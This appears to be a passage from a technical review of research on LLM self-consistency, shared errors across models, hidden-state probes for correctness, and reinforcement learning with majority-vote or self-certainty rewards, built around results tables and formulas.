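| Probe, trained on the same dataset | 0.909 | 0.807 |
| Same, plus a probe on a second model | 0.937 | 0.864 |
| Probe, trained on the other dataset | 0.886 | 0.749 |
| Same, plus a probe on a second model | 0.922 | 0.828 |

The result for semantic entropy follows almost directly from its definition. A self-consistent error has no spread, so it looks at least as certain as any correct answer. The declines for P(True) and the probes are more informative, because neither signal depends on counting answers. The model's internal states still contain some evidence of these errors, but less than they contain of errors that vary across samples.

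Tan and colleagues gave a second model the question and the first model's answer, trained a probe on the second model's activations, and took a weighted average of the two models' probe scores. Part of the gain probably comes from using a second model with more knowledge. For Qwen2.5-7B's self-consistent errors on SciQ, the original probe scored 0.825, and a probe on the much larger Llama-3.1-70B scored 0.874 by itself. But a Llama model with only 3 billion parameters also helped. Its probe scored 0.813 by itself, yet the combination reached 0.845, so the two models' states must have contained partly different information.

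All these AUROCs are calculated across answers to different questions, so they are more useful for deciding when to distrust an answer than for choosing one. They matter for selection to the extent that the same signals also fail to detect a wrong answer that appears in most samples but not all. Tan and colleagues suggest misconceptions in the training data or biases from later training as possible causes, but didn't test either.

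### Does reasoning make errors more alike?

Reasoning models usually differ from other models in size, data and training, so comparing them can't isolate the effect of reasoning. Althoubi avoided this problem by comparing the same Qwen3 weights with reasoning mode on and off. The table shows the average collision index for eight samples per question.

| Benchmark | 8B, reasoning off | 8B, reasoning on | 32B, reasoning off | 32B, reasoning on |
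|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 0.379 | 0.509 | 0.297 | 0.487 |
| AIME | 0.141 | 0.263 | 0.096 | 0.193 |
| AMC | 0.218 | 0.253 | 0.163 | 0.594 |
| GPQA Diamond | 0.650 | 0.771 | 0.609 | 0.744 |
| MMLU-Pro | 0.601 | 0.748 | 0.590 | 0.771 |

In all ten comparisons, errors clustered more when reasoning was on. If reasoning had no effect and the comparisons were independent, that would happen by chance about one time in 1,000. The comparisons aren't fully independent, because they come from two models and five sets of questions. Four of the ten individual intervals include zero, so the main evidence is the consistent direction.

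Differences in accuracy could have skewed this comparison. The index can only be computed on problems with at least two wrong samples, and the 8B model had 117 such problems on MATH-500 with reasoning off but only 25 with it on. Those 25 might simply have been problems with an especially tempting wrong answer. Althoubi therefore repeated the comparison on problems where both modes made at least two errors. The index was still higher with reasoning on in all nine comparisons with enough data, and the median difference fell only slightly, from 0.133 to 0.124.

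Option position accounts for some of the agreement on multiple-choice questions, but it can't explain the result on the three mathematics benchmarks, which have no options. The finding is about whether a model reasons at all, and more reasoning may not have the same effect. Althoubi cites earlier work in which forcing a model to continue past its natural stopping point made its answers more varied.

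Errors clustered strongly even with reasoning off. The two models had indexes of 0.650 and 0.609 on GPQA Diamond, where random choice among the three wrong options would give 0.33. In Bahuguna's study, agreement couldn't identify the questions on which voting backfired. Althoubi suggests that reasoning explains this, but Bahuguna's models had no reasoning training, so something else must explain at least part of it.

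If reasoning concentrates errors, voting might help reasoning models less, but Althoubi found an offsetting effect. Reasoning also leaves fewer questions on which the spread of wrong answers could decide the vote. Averaged over the ten combinations of model size and benchmark, the share of questions on which fewer than half of the samples were correct was 36.9% without reasoning and 13.6% with it, a reduction by a factor of 2.7. The factor ranged from 1.4 on GPQA Diamond to 6.5 on AMC.

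These figures include questions with no correct samples, where the spread of wrong answers makes no difference. On questions where at least one sample but fewer than half were correct, the vote still picked the right answer 14.4% of the time for the four models without reasoning and 9.8% for the four with it. The difference is in the expected direction and appears in both sizes of Qwen3, but there were too few such questions to rule out chance ($p=0.10$).

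The two effects roughly cancelled on MATH-500, where going from one sample to eight removed about 25% of the errors for both reasoning and non-reasoning models. On the other four benchmarks combined, it removed 16.3% of the errors for reasoning models and 9.1% for non-reasoning models. Voting therefore still helps reasoning models, but when they fail, the wrong answer tends to have more votes than when non-reasoning models fail.

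### A fixed preference, or something more?

A model's samples may agree on a wrong answer simply because the model tends to give that answer to that question. Some further dependence between the samples could also make them agree more than this tendency predicts. *Decomposing Wrong-Consensus Agreement in LLM Self-Consistency* tries to separate these two causes.

The analysis uses several batches of samples for each question and keeps the batches whose majority answer is wrong. It measures the share of samples that gave this answer, then simulates batches under three null models, which differ in how they distribute the wrong answers. In all three, the samples within a batch are independent:

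- **Uniform errors:** every wrong answer to a question is equally likely.
- **Fixed preference:** some wrong answers are more likely than others, in proportions estimated from the other batches for the same question.
- **Varying preference:** the proportions also change from one batch to the next.

The simulated batches go through the same filter, so only those with a wrong majority count. The main result is the coverage,

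$$\phi=\frac{\text{average agreement in simulated wrong batches}}{\text{average agreement in real wrong batches}}$$

and the remainder is $1-\phi$. If real wrong batches agree 80% of the time and simulated ones 72%, the null model covers 90% of the agreement and leaves 10% unexplained.

For the GPT-4.1 results, the researchers reused Ding's data, which has 50 samples per batch. For the open-weight results, they drew four batches of 32 samples per question from five Qwen and Gemma models, using one prompt and one temperature.

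| Null model | GPT-4.1 family, GPQA Diamond | GPT-4.1 family, AIME | Open-weight models, both benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform errors | 43–55% | 34–44% | 43–67% |
| Fixed preference | 81–93% | 59–78% | 100–106% |
| Varying preference | 85–101% | 140–210% | not reported |

For the open-weight models, a fixed preference for certain wrong answers explains all of the agreement. This is expected, because separate samples from one model with one prompt are independent draws from the same distribution. The values slightly above 100% come from estimating each preference from only three batches, and simulations with known preferences reproduced the excess. These results don't show where the preference comes from.

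The unexplained remainder for GPT-4.1 could be due to the models or to how the samples were collected. All the GPT-4.1 results use Ding's data, which came from 53 people who wrote their own prompts, while each open-weight model always received the same prompt. The comparison therefore can't separate the two explanations.

The prompts are the more likely explanation. If changing the prompt shifts which wrong answer the model prefers, samples with the same prompt will agree more than an average over other people's prompts predicts. The varying-preference model allows for such shifts, and it more than accounts for the remainder on AIME. Fortuna and Bertalanič saw this effect directly when some of their models received different versions of the prompt in different runs. Errors on the same question had correlations of up to 0.65, which fell to nearly zero once the analysis accounted for the run.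 Sampling GPT-4.1 repeatedly with one fixed prompt would settle whether the prompts are the cause.

If prompts shift the preference, varying them between samples might let a vote average out part of the shared error, as shuffling the options can. When Fortuna and Bertalanič gave each sample different instructions, the combined estimates improved, but the gain wasn't significant after correction for multiple comparisons. Separately, further training can strengthen a preference.

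### Other models share many of the same errors

Different models often give the same wrong answer, which limits how much asking a second model can help. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) compared the answers of 71 models on one public leaderboard and 349 on another. When two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time on the first leaderboard and 42% on the second, compared with 33% and 13% if they had chosen randomly among the wrong options. Agreement was higher between models from the same company, between models of similar size, and between accurate models, even those with nothing obvious in common.

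Tan and colleagues report a lower rate of shared errors. Llama-3.1-70B consistently repeated Qwen2.5-14B's error on only 9.6% of the questions where Qwen2.5-14B made a self-consistent error. This is compatible with Kim and colleagues' result because the two rates are computed over different sets of questions. Kim and colleagues look only at questions both models got wrong, while Tan and colleagues include those the second model got right or answered inconsistently. A second model often avoids the first one's mistake, but when it is also wrong, it frequently makes the same one.

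Current frontier models share errors too. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) had models judge which of two responses was better. GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 were each right 91% to 93% of the time. The average correlation between their errors was 0.56, which makes the three judges worth about 1.4 independent ones. The errors of frontier models from different companies were about as correlated as those of three Gemini models. The errors of a frontier judge and a small open-weight judge had a correlation of only 0.07, but the small judges were weaker, and a panel of 11 that included open-weight models voted correctly 91.5% of the time, compared with 93.3% for the three frontier judges.

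Shared errors also limit what any combination of models can achieve. Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, tested 67 models from 21 providers. All of them failed on 17 of 330 MATH-500 problems, or 5.2%. Correlations between pairs of models predicted only 2.3%, so models with low pairwise correlation can still all fail on the same question. The rate of shared failure was 12.7% on GPQA questions without answer options. A majority vote can also score well below the limit set by shared errors. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), at least one of 15 models was right on 98.4% of questions, but their majority vote scored 84.3%, below the best single model's 90.5%. The models that missed a question chose the same wrong option 87% of the time, on average.

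Some of these apparent errors come from faults in the benchmark. In *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (2024), all 37 models got the same 160 MMLU-Pro questions wrong. On seven of these questions, at least 36 models agreed on one answer, and in six of those cases the answer key was wrong or more than one option was correct. Most of the 160 questions had a valid key, however, so faulty questions don't explain most shared errors.

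Models still share errors when their answers are read from their activations. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, had pairs of open-weight models judge the same true or false claims. Both models in a pair accepted a false claim 13.3% of the time according to their outputs and 9.1% according to probes on their activations. The rate was lower for the probes because each was more accurate. Their errors were at least as correlated, at 0.28 compared with 0.25 for the outputs.

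The relation between correlation and joint errors explains why choosing a different model family helps so little. If two models have error rates $p_1$ and $p_2$ and their errors have correlation $\rho$, both are wrong with probability

$$p_1p_2+\rho\sqrt{p_1(1-p_1)\,p_2(1-p_2)}.$$

If two probes are each wrong 20% of the time, reducing the correlation between their errors from 0.36 to 0.26 lowers the rate at which both are wrong only from 9.8% to 8.2%. Gorbett and colleagues saw the same drop in correlation when they paired probes from different families instead of the same one. The rate of joint errors fell from 9.8% to 8.9% with one kind of probe but rose from 8.4% to 8.9% with another.

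Choosing models for their differences can still bring modest gains. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) compared groups of models selected for diversity with equally capable groups. The diverse groups returned fewer wrong majority answers on all ten benchmarks, including 9.0 instead of 9.9 per 100 questions on MMLU-Pro. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard questions, they returned 4.3 fewer wrong answers per 100 questions, but left 5.5 more unanswered and got 1.2 fewer right.

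Shen and Yao consulted three other models only when Qwen3's intermediate and final answers differed. This raised average accuracy across seven benchmarks by 3.05 points for the 4B model and 2.45 points for the 8B model. One of the three was Llama-3.3-70B, which is far larger than either Qwen3 model, so the gain may come as much from using stronger models as from using models that make different errors.

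## Does the signal add anything an outside observer could not see?

When one model checks another's answer, it is an outside observer with access only to the question and the written response. The answering model's token probabilities and activations could give it an advantage over that observer, but only if they contain information about correctness that isn't visible in the text. A score that predicts correctness isn't enough to show this, because a probe's score can predict correctness well just by tracking the length of the response or the difficulty of the question.

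Most studies that test whether a model's internal signals add anything an outside observer could not see find that the observer does about as well. Some evidence suggests that the signals carry private information on factual questions, but most of it comes from comparing different questions, so it has little bearing on choosing among samples for the same question. A signal can be a good selector without being private, but if counting tokens works as well as a probe, there is no reason to record activations and collect labeled examples.

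### Length and hedging words

Response length is the easiest control to measure, and it is relevant because wrong responses tend to be longer. *U-Space* (2026) pools responses from three models and reports that the median incorrect response was 1.33 to 4.79 times as long as the median correct one, depending on the benchmark, though the lengths of correct and incorrect responses overlapped heavily.

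Althoubi used length as a confidence score, treating shorter responses as more likely to be right. Across eight models, the AUROC ran from 0.757 to 0.965 on the three mathematics benchmarks and from 0.521 to 0.798 on the two multiple-choice ones. The highest value, on AMC, is above the range of 0.79 to 0.95 that Bulut cites for hidden-state probes. Reasoning training doesn't explain the high values, since the average on MATH-500 was 0.872 for reasoning models and 0.878 for the others.

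These AUROCs pool answers to different problems, and harder problems lead to longer responses. With reasoning on, Qwen3-8B wrote about 5,300 tokens per problem on MATH-500 and 16,100 on AIME. Length may therefore mostly reflect difficulty. It also didn't help as a voting weight in the same study, and it transferred poorly. For every model, length's AUROC was 0.079 to 0.220 lower on the other four benchmarks than on MATH-500.

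A signal that seems to measure a model's doubt can turn out to measure the length of its response. Althoubi counted the hedging words in Qwen3-8B's responses to MATH-500, and the count had an AUROC of 0.807. But longer responses have more words of every kind. After Althoubi removed the part of the count that length could predict, the AUROC fell to 0.474, slightly below chance. Dividing the count by length, a weaker correction, left an AUROC of 0.611.

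The grader can introduce a length effect of its own. If it wrongly accepts long answers more often than short ones, a score that rises with length will look better than it is, because it partly predicts the grader's mistakes. *Revisiting Uncertainty Quantification Evaluation in Language Models* (Santilli, Golinski and colleagues, 2025) showed that a bias shared by the score and the grader pushes the AUROC in a consistent direction, so collecting more data doesn't correct it. Althoubi mostly avoided this by requiring an exact match with the reference answer. However, responses with no readable option letter counted as wrong and tended to be long, which made length look like a somewhat better predictor of correctness on multiple-choice questions.

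Some benchmarks have the model process prewritten answers instead of generating its own. In *PARALLAX*, Hussain and Kantarcioglu (2026) found that this inflated the AUROCs of error detectors by up to 0.43 on four of six widely used collections. With the effect removed, most detectors were close to chance. Two trained probes still reached an AUROC of 0.91 on one collection, but every method scored between 0.43 and 0.57 on a harder one.

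### Lucky guesses limit multiple-choice scores

On multiple-choice questions, even a very good signal can have a modest AUROC, because some correct answers are lucky guesses. Althoubi derives a ceiling from a simple model. Suppose a model knows the answer to a fraction $K$ of the questions and guesses at random on the rest, where each guess is right with probability $c$. Its accuracy is

$$a=K+(1-K)c,\qquad\text{so}\qquad K=\frac{a-c}{1-c}.$$

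Of its correct answers, a fraction $K/a$ come from knowledge, and an ideal score would rank all of these above every wrong answer. The remaining fraction, $(1-K)c/a$, are lucky guesses. Nothing in the model's output distinguishes a lucky guess from an unlucky one, so the score ranks a lucky guess above a wrong answer only half the time. The highest possible AUROC is therefore

$$\text{ceiling}=\frac{K}{a}+\frac{1}{2}\cdot\frac{(1-K)\,c}{a}.$$

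Gemma-3-12B was right on 38.6% of GPQA Diamond answers, where guessing would score 25%. By the formula, it got 18.1% of the questions right without guessing, and 53% of its correct answers were lucky guesses. This puts the ceiling on AUROC at 0.735. Agreement among its samples had an AUROC of 0.605, which looks less weak against that ceiling than against a perfect score of 1. In each of the 16 combinations of model and multiple-choice benchmark, the AUROC of agreement was at least 0.094 below its ceiling.

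The ceiling is a useful reference point but not a strict limit, because it assumes that the model never does worse than guessing. If the model assigns high probability to a wrong option on some questions, as models often do, a score that identified those questions could exceed the ceiling.

The same simple model implies a stricter limit on selection. If a language model always answers correctly when it knows the answer, only the questions it guesses on will have both right and wrong answers among their samples. No signal from the language model could then rank a right answer above a wrong answer to the same question more than half the time, even with an AUROC of 0.735 over all questions. An outside judge who knows the answer could still pick the right sample.

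### Choosing by the form of the response

In *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models*, Jan Kirin tested whether a probe chooses better samples than surface features do. The model, Ouro-RLTT, has 2.6 billion parameters and is "looped", meaning it runs the same 48 layers four times for every token. The probe used hidden states from all four passes. The model answered each logic puzzle four times. Each puzzle gave a few facts and rules and asked whether a statement was true, false or unknown.

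Among the puzzles kept out of training, 39 had both correct and incorrect responses. The probe chose correctly on 34 of them, compared with 23.0 expected from a random pick. But a selector without access to the hidden states chose correctly on 35. It used only the response's length, a length ratio, whether the response had a final-answer line, and whether it had reached the token limit. On 34 of the 39 puzzles, at least one response had no readable answer, usually because the model had run out of tokens. On 26 of those 34, avoiding such responses guaranteed a correct choice.

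Kirin then resampled until every puzzle had four readable answers, without checking whether they were correct. This left 32 mixed puzzles.

| Selector | First pool (39 puzzles) | Second pool (32 puzzles) |
|---|---|---|
| Random pick (expected) | 23.0 | 20.7 |
| Surface features | 35 | 24 |
| Probe | 34 | 27 |

In the second pool, the probe recovered 56% of the gain available over a random pick, compared with 29% for surface features. The hidden states may therefore contain information that surface features don't. But the probe's advantage is only three puzzles, and the interval for the difference in accuracy runs from −6 to 25 percentage points.

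A model that reads the text is a stronger outside observer than a list of surface features. In a separate test on new puzzles, Kirin gave a probe only the first 48 tokens of each response and excluded responses that had already stated an answer. Across 73 pairs of one correct and one incorrect response to the same puzzle, the probe scored the correct one higher 74% of the time, compared with 52% for token confidence and features of the puzzle.

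However, a simple classifier based on the words in the prompt and the same 48 tokens ranked 75% of the pairs correctly. DeBERTa, a language model fine-tuned on the same text, ranked 72% correctly. The probe found a real difference between the samples, but most or all of it was also visible in the text.

The difference seems related to how soon a response reaches its answer. In a larger set of 237 pairs, the incorrect response gave its final answer earlier than the correct one 78% of the time. The probe ranked 76% of those pairs correctly, but only 52% of the others. This pattern may be specific to the puzzles. On grade-school mathematics problems, a probe ranked 53% of pairs correctly, which could be due to chance.

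In Kirin, adding the early probe to a baseline that used all four finished responses also made a negligible difference on both the puzzles and the mathematics problems. The baseline used the responses' length, token confidence and agreement, along with features of the question, to decide which answers to withhold. The probe's remaining advantage is that it is available sooner.

### What hidden states add to everything else

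A probe's AUROC on its own doesn't reveal how much it would add to the information a system already has. Li, Ma and Wang (2026), in *Detecting Errors in Large Language Model Responses*, measured this by comparing a combined baseline with and without hidden states. The baseline used five kinds of information:

- the answer itself
- its surface form, such as length and format
- the text of the answer
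- token probabilities, stated confidence and agreement among samples
- the prompt

This baseline includes the model's token probabilities, which an outside observer would not have, so the test measures what activations add to all the other signals.

The researchers used two cybersecurity tasks. In the recall task, the model had to give the catalogue number of an attack technique or software weakness, and a response was wrong if it contained a number that didn't exist. The other task was multiple choice. The table shows the AUROC for detecting errors.

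| Task and model | Baseline | Hidden states alone | Both | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recall, Qwen2.5-7B | 0.9889 | 0.9438 | 0.9905 | 0.0016 |
| Recall, Llama-3.1-8B | 0.9712 | 0.9148 | 0.9752 | 0.0040 |
| Multiple choice, Qwen2.5-7B | 0.8198 | 0.8292 | 0.8487 | 0.0289 |
| Multiple choice, Llama-3.1-8B | 0.7465 | 0.7916 | 0.8061 | 0.0596 |
| Same, with the full response in the baseline | 0.7689 | 0.7916 | 0.8075 | 0.0387 |

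Hidden states added the least on the recall task, even though they did best there when used alone. A better way of reading Qwen's hidden states raised their standalone AUROC on this task from 0.9438 to 0.9780, but the gain from adding them rose only to 0.0043.

Part of the reason is that the recall baseline was already nearly perfect. For Qwen, the catalogue number alone gave an AUROC of 0.9826, perhaps because the same invented numbers could appear in both the training and test data. The gains on the two tasks are more similar when measured as a share of the gap between the baseline and a perfect score. The signal closes about 14% of that gap on recall, and 16% to 17% on multiple choice when the baseline includes the full response.

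The two Llama rows for multiple choice show how a weak baseline can exaggerate the value of hidden states. The first baseline used only the text of the chosen option, although Llama usually explained its choice. Adding the explanation to the baseline reduced the gain from hidden states by a third. Li and colleagues also found that removing token probabilities and agreement from the baseline increased this gain but lowered the detector's combined accuracy.

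Each multiple-choice question had only one graded response, so those gains don't measure selection.

The value of hidden states also varies between models. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* found a gain of about three points or less for Qwen3-1.7B, but 21 to 25 points for Llama 3.2 3B on two sets of factual questions. About 81% of Llama's advantage remained when the probe was applied to another dataset. But the baseline used only simple features of the prompt, such as its words and subject area. Another language model reading the same question might have achieved much of the same gain.

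### Models judging themselves and each other

If a model has private information about its own correctness, it should predict its own successes better than another model of similar ability can. *Generalized Correctness Models* (Xiao, Patil and colleagues, 2026) tested this by having models judge their own answers and those of other models, using the judge's P(True) as the score for each response.

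The table shows the AUROC for five models without any training for the task.

| Model that answered | Judged by itself | Judged by the best other model |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 0.633 | 0.844 (Qwen3-8B) |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.695 | 0.823 (Qwen3-8B) |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.717 | 0.819 (Qwen3-8B) |
| Gemma-3-4B | 0.587 | 0.822 (Qwen3-8B) |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.794 | 0.716 (Llama-3.1-8B) |

Qwen3-8B was the best judge of every model, including itself, so the quality of the judge mattered more than whether it had written the answer. It scored lowest when judging its own answers. A model may tend to accept its own mistakes, but a strong model's mistakes may also be harder for any judge to spot.

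A judge that knows more can recognize more wrong answers, which could hide any advantage a model gets from access to its own internal signals. Xiao and colleagues therefore also trained two larger models to predict correctness from the question alone, because knowing the right answer helps much less when there is no answer to check.

| Model that answered | Judge | AUROC with the answer | AUROC without the answer |
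|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-72B | Qwen2.5-72B | 0.838 | 0.763 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | Llama-3-70B | 0.784 | 0.732 |
| Llama-3-70B | Llama-3-70B | 0.788 | 0.747 |
| Llama-3-70B | Qwen2.5-72B | 0.875 | 0.753 |

When the answer was shown, Qwen was much better than Llama at judging Llama's responses. Without the answer, the differences were small. Averaged over both models, self-prediction was about 0.01 better than prediction by the other model when the answer was not shown, and about 0.02 worse when it was. Neither difference suggests that a model has a dependable private advantage in judging its own responses.

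Useful information about a model's errors can come from outside the model. Xiao and colleagues trained one copy of Qwen3-8B on its own record of right and wrong answers, and another on the records of eight models, including Qwen3-8B. The first copy predicted Qwen3-8B's correctness with an AUROC of 0.835, and the second with an AUROC of 0.867. The second copy saw about eight times as many examples, so the comparison doesn't show how much of the gain came from the variety of models and how much from the extra data.

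A second model can also be used to judge an answer without training it or asking it an explicit question. In *Cross-Model Disagreement as a Label-Free Correctness Signal*, Gorbett and Jana (2026) had one model read another's answer and measured how improbable the answer's tokens were under the reading model. On MMLU, this measure had an average AUROC of 0.73, compared with 0.59 for the answering model's own entropy. When Qwen2.5-7B read OLMo-7B's answers, the measure had an AUROC of 0.896, compared with 0.503 for OLMo's own entropy. Qwen was the more accurate of the two, but across all the pairs of models, a more capable reader didn't reliably give a better signal.

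On TriviaQA, however, Llama-3-8B's own token probabilities had an AUROC of 0.885, compared with 0.772 for Qwen's reading of Llama's answers. The answering model's own signals can therefore be better than a particular outside reader's.

All of these tests compare answers to different questions, so none of them measures selection directly.

### How shared difficulty can hide an advantage

A probe on a model's own activations could have an advantage that ordinary tests miss. Suppose models A and B are either both right or both wrong on 80 of 100 questions. An observer who knew which questions B got right could predict the same results for A and be correct 80 times, without knowing anything about A. A probe on B's activations can use the same overlap to predict A's correctness, so it may match a probe on A's activations even if only A's activations contain information specific to A.

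Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Masked by Consensus* with Qwen2.5-7B, Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-9B. For each model, they trained probes to predict whether it would answer a question correctly. One probe used the model's own hidden states, and the others used the hidden states of different models reading the same question. The models' results matched on about 80% of factual questions and 75% of mathematics problems.

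On the full test sets, a model's own probe had no consistent advantage. The researchers then looked only at questions that one model got right and the other got wrong, without retraining the probes. The model's own probe now did better on factual questions in all nine combinations of model and dataset, but it had no advantage on mathematics problems.

The advantage on factual questions is about 5% of the remaining distance to a perfect AUROC. In a version of the test that added a larger outside model, the differences in AUROC were between 0.015 and 0.034. For Gemma on TriviaQA, the gain of 0.034 closed 6.8% of the distance, which implies that the best outside probe scored about 0.50, the level of chance, and Gemma's own probe only about 0.53.

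Restricting the test to disagreements also puts the outside probe at a disadvantage. In the example with 100 questions, an observer who relies on B would be wrong on all 20 disagreements. An outside probe that partly tracks its own model's success has the same problem. The test can reveal information specific to a model, but the gap it measures is probably larger than the gap on ordinary questions. On the full factual sets, the gap ranged from −0.012 to 0.021.

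Ashuach and colleagues suggest that factual questions differ from mathematics because models remember different facts, while the structure of a mathematics problem makes it hard for all of them. The results by layer fit this explanation. On factual questions, the advantage was near zero in the early layers and grew in the later ones, where earlier research has found signs of factual recall. In mathematics, no layer showed a consistent advantage.

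Much of what these probes detect is still visible in the question. When the researchers trained new probes on the model's hidden states for only the names and nouns in each question, these kept 54% to 75% of the original probes' advantage over chance on the three factual datasets. Seo, Lee and Yeo (2025) warn in *Quantifying Genuine Awareness in Hallucination Prediction Beyond Question-Side Shortcuts* that a probe may learn that a model usually fails on a subject, and then predict failure even for facts about it that the model knows.

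Ashuach and colleagues' probes read the question before the model has answered, so they give every sample for that question the same score. The closest evidence on selecting answers to factual questions is still the hidden-knowledge study by Gekhman and colleagues, but they compared their probe only with scores from the same model. A probe on a second model reading the same answers might have done just as well. In Tan and colleagues' study, a probe on a smaller Llama model did nearly as well as the answering model's own probe across different questions.

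## What happens when a model is trained on the answers it prefers?

A selector doesn't change the model's weights, so if it picks a wrong answer, the model can still produce the right one next time, and a better selector could find it. Several recent methods use the same signals as rewards in reinforcement learning, which makes the model more likely to write the answers a selector would have chosen. When those answers are wrong, training can make the right answer so rare that no selector will find it. These methods often raise accuracy at first, sometimes above that of the original model's majority vote. With long training on many questions, accuracy usually falls again, and the outputs can degenerate completely.

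### Two rewards without an answer key

The two best-known methods both use group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a common form of reinforcement learning for language models. The model writes $G$ responses to a question, and response $i$ gets a reward $r_i$. GRPO then computes an advantage for each response:

$$A_i=\frac{r_i-\text{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\text{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}$$

Training makes the tokens of a response more likely if the response's advantage is positive and less likely if the advantage is negative. The reward is normally 1 for a correct answer and 0 for an incorrect one, so computing it requires an answer key.

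Zuo, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *TTRL*, replace the key with a vote. TTRL stands for test-time reinforcement learning. The model answers each question 64 times, and a response with final answer $y_i$ gets the reward

$$r_i=\mathbf{1}[y_i=y_{\text{maj}}],$$

where $y_{\text{maj}}$ is the most common answer. If five of eight responses agree, for example, those five get an advantage of 0.77 and the other three get −1.29, whether or not the five are correct.

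Zuo and colleagues trained each model on a benchmark's questions, without the answers, and then tested it on the same questions. The table shows the average accuracy of a single sample, in percent, before and after training.

| Model | AIME 2024 | AMC | MATH-500 | GPQA Diamond |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 12.9 → 40.2 | 35.6 → 68.1 | 46.7 → 83.4 | 29.1 → 27.7 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 7.9 → 24.0 | 32.6 → 59.3 | 55.8 → 83.2 | 33.2 → 37.7 |
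| Llama-3.1-8B | 4.6 → 10.0 | 23.3 → 32.3 | 48.6 → 63.7 | 30.8 → 34.1 |
| Qwen3-8B, reasoning off | 26.9 → 46.7 | 57.8 → 69.1 | 82.3 → 89.3 | 48.1 → 53.0 |

*Learning to Reason without External Rewards* (Zhao, Kang et al., 2025) introduces Intuitor, which sets $r_i$ to the response's self-certainty, the average distance of its next-token distributions from a uniform one. This reward can be computed without checking whether answers match, so it also works for code. The table shows results, again in percent, for Qwen2.5-3B after training on the MATH dataset with each of three rewards.

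| Reward | GSM8K | MATH-500 | LiveCodeBench | CRUXEval-O |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (before training) | 67.3 | 54.4 | 9.3 | 23.6 |
| Correct answer | 82.6 | 63.6 | 8.5 | 34.1 |
| Majority answer | 82.0 | 63.6 | 8.6 | 29.9 |
| Self-certainty | 79.2 | 61.2 | 15.3 | 41.6 |

In mathematics, rewarding the majority answer worked about as well as rewarding the correct one, and rewarding self-certainty worked slightly less well. Self-certainty did better on both code benchmarks, although the training set had no code. Zhao and colleagues suggest that rewarding self-certainty encourages the model to explain its reasoning before it writes a program.

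Part of these gains comes from learning to give a readable answer. Intuitor raised the smaller Qwen2.5-1.5B from 0.2% to 71.1% on GSM8K, but before training that model responded to chat prompts with repetitive nonsense. TTRL's results may show the same effect. Before training, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B solved 25.9% of the easiest MATH-500 problems and 36.3% of the medium ones, so something other than difficulty was causing many of its failures. Training cut its responses to the easiest problems from about 2,340 tokens to 620, with a limit of 3,072. Many of the early failures were probably responses that rambled or never reached an answer.

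### What repeated updates do to one question

Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *No Free Lunch*, derive a simple form of the update. If $\pi_k(a)$ is the probability of answer $a$ after $k$ updates, $A(a)$ is its advantage and $\eta$ is the step size, then

$$\pi_{k+1}(a)\propto \pi_k(a)\,e^{\eta A(a)}.$$

If the majority answer gets a reward of 1 and all other answers get 0, the majority answer's advantage is 1 higher than the others', as long as the advantages aren't divided by the standard deviation as in GRPO. A step size of 1 then multiplies the odds of the majority answer by $e$, about 2.72. Suppose a wrong answer has probability 0.6 and the right one 0.4, and the vote always picks the wrong one.

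| Updates | Probability of the right answer | Chance that eight samples include it |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.40 | 98% |
| 1 | 0.20 | 83% |
| 2 | 0.08 | 50% |
| 3 | 0.03 | 23% |

The last column shows the question's contribution to the ceiling. A selector that could recognize the right answer would nearly always find it among the samples before training, but less than a quarter of the time after three updates.

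A second question with the probabilities reversed would improve just as fast, from 0.60 to 0.80, 0.92 and 0.97, so the average over the two questions would stay at 0.5. If training on one question has no effect on the others, the probability of a correct answer to each question ends near 1 if that answer was the most likely at the start, and near 0 otherwise. The accuracy of a single sample then approaches the original model's majority-vote accuracy, but voting or selecting among several samples no longer helps.

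*When Does Exploration Prevent Collapse?* (Hwang and Hwang, 2026) proves a version of this result for a single question in isolation. In its model, the reward for an answer is the probability that another sample agrees with it, and an exploration term pulls the probabilities toward equality. When this term is too weak, the answer that was most likely at the start is also the most likely at the end of almost every run. A stronger term can keep the model producing several answers. But if the term treats all answers alike, it preserves their ranking by probability, so the right answer can remain among the samples without ever becoming the majority.

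The example also assumes that the vote always finds the most likely answer. *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) identifies chance in a finite sample as a second source of wrong labels. If a model gives two answers with probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4, the less likely one wins 29% of votes among seven samples but only about 5% of votes among 64. A small vote therefore sometimes rewards the right answer when it is the less likely one, but just as often penalizes it when it is the more likely one.

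### How accuracy can pass the original vote

In real training, learning from one question also affects the model's answers to others, because the model uses the same weights for all of them. If the majority answer is right on many questions, rewarding it may strengthen a method that also works on questions where the majority was wrong. Later votes then produce more accurate labels, and the model can keep improving.

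TTRL's results fit this account. When Zuo and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B on AMC, its average sample accuracy ended more than 20 points above the accuracy of the original model's 16-sample vote. The vote's accuracy also rose during training. In a similar comparison, Qwen2.5-Math-7B surpassed its original 64-sample vote on every benchmark, and training it on one benchmark improved its results on the others. These gains show that training did more than teach the model to reproduce its original voted answers, although better formatting may explain some of the improvement across benchmarks.

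Zuo and colleagues offer another reason why training works despite so many wrong labels. On AIME 2024, the majority answer of Qwen2.5-Math-7B was right for only 37% of questions at first, yet 92% of the rewards matched those an answer key would have given. The model's wrong answers varied widely, so when the majority answer was wrong, most of the wrong answers still differed from it and correctly received a reward of 0.

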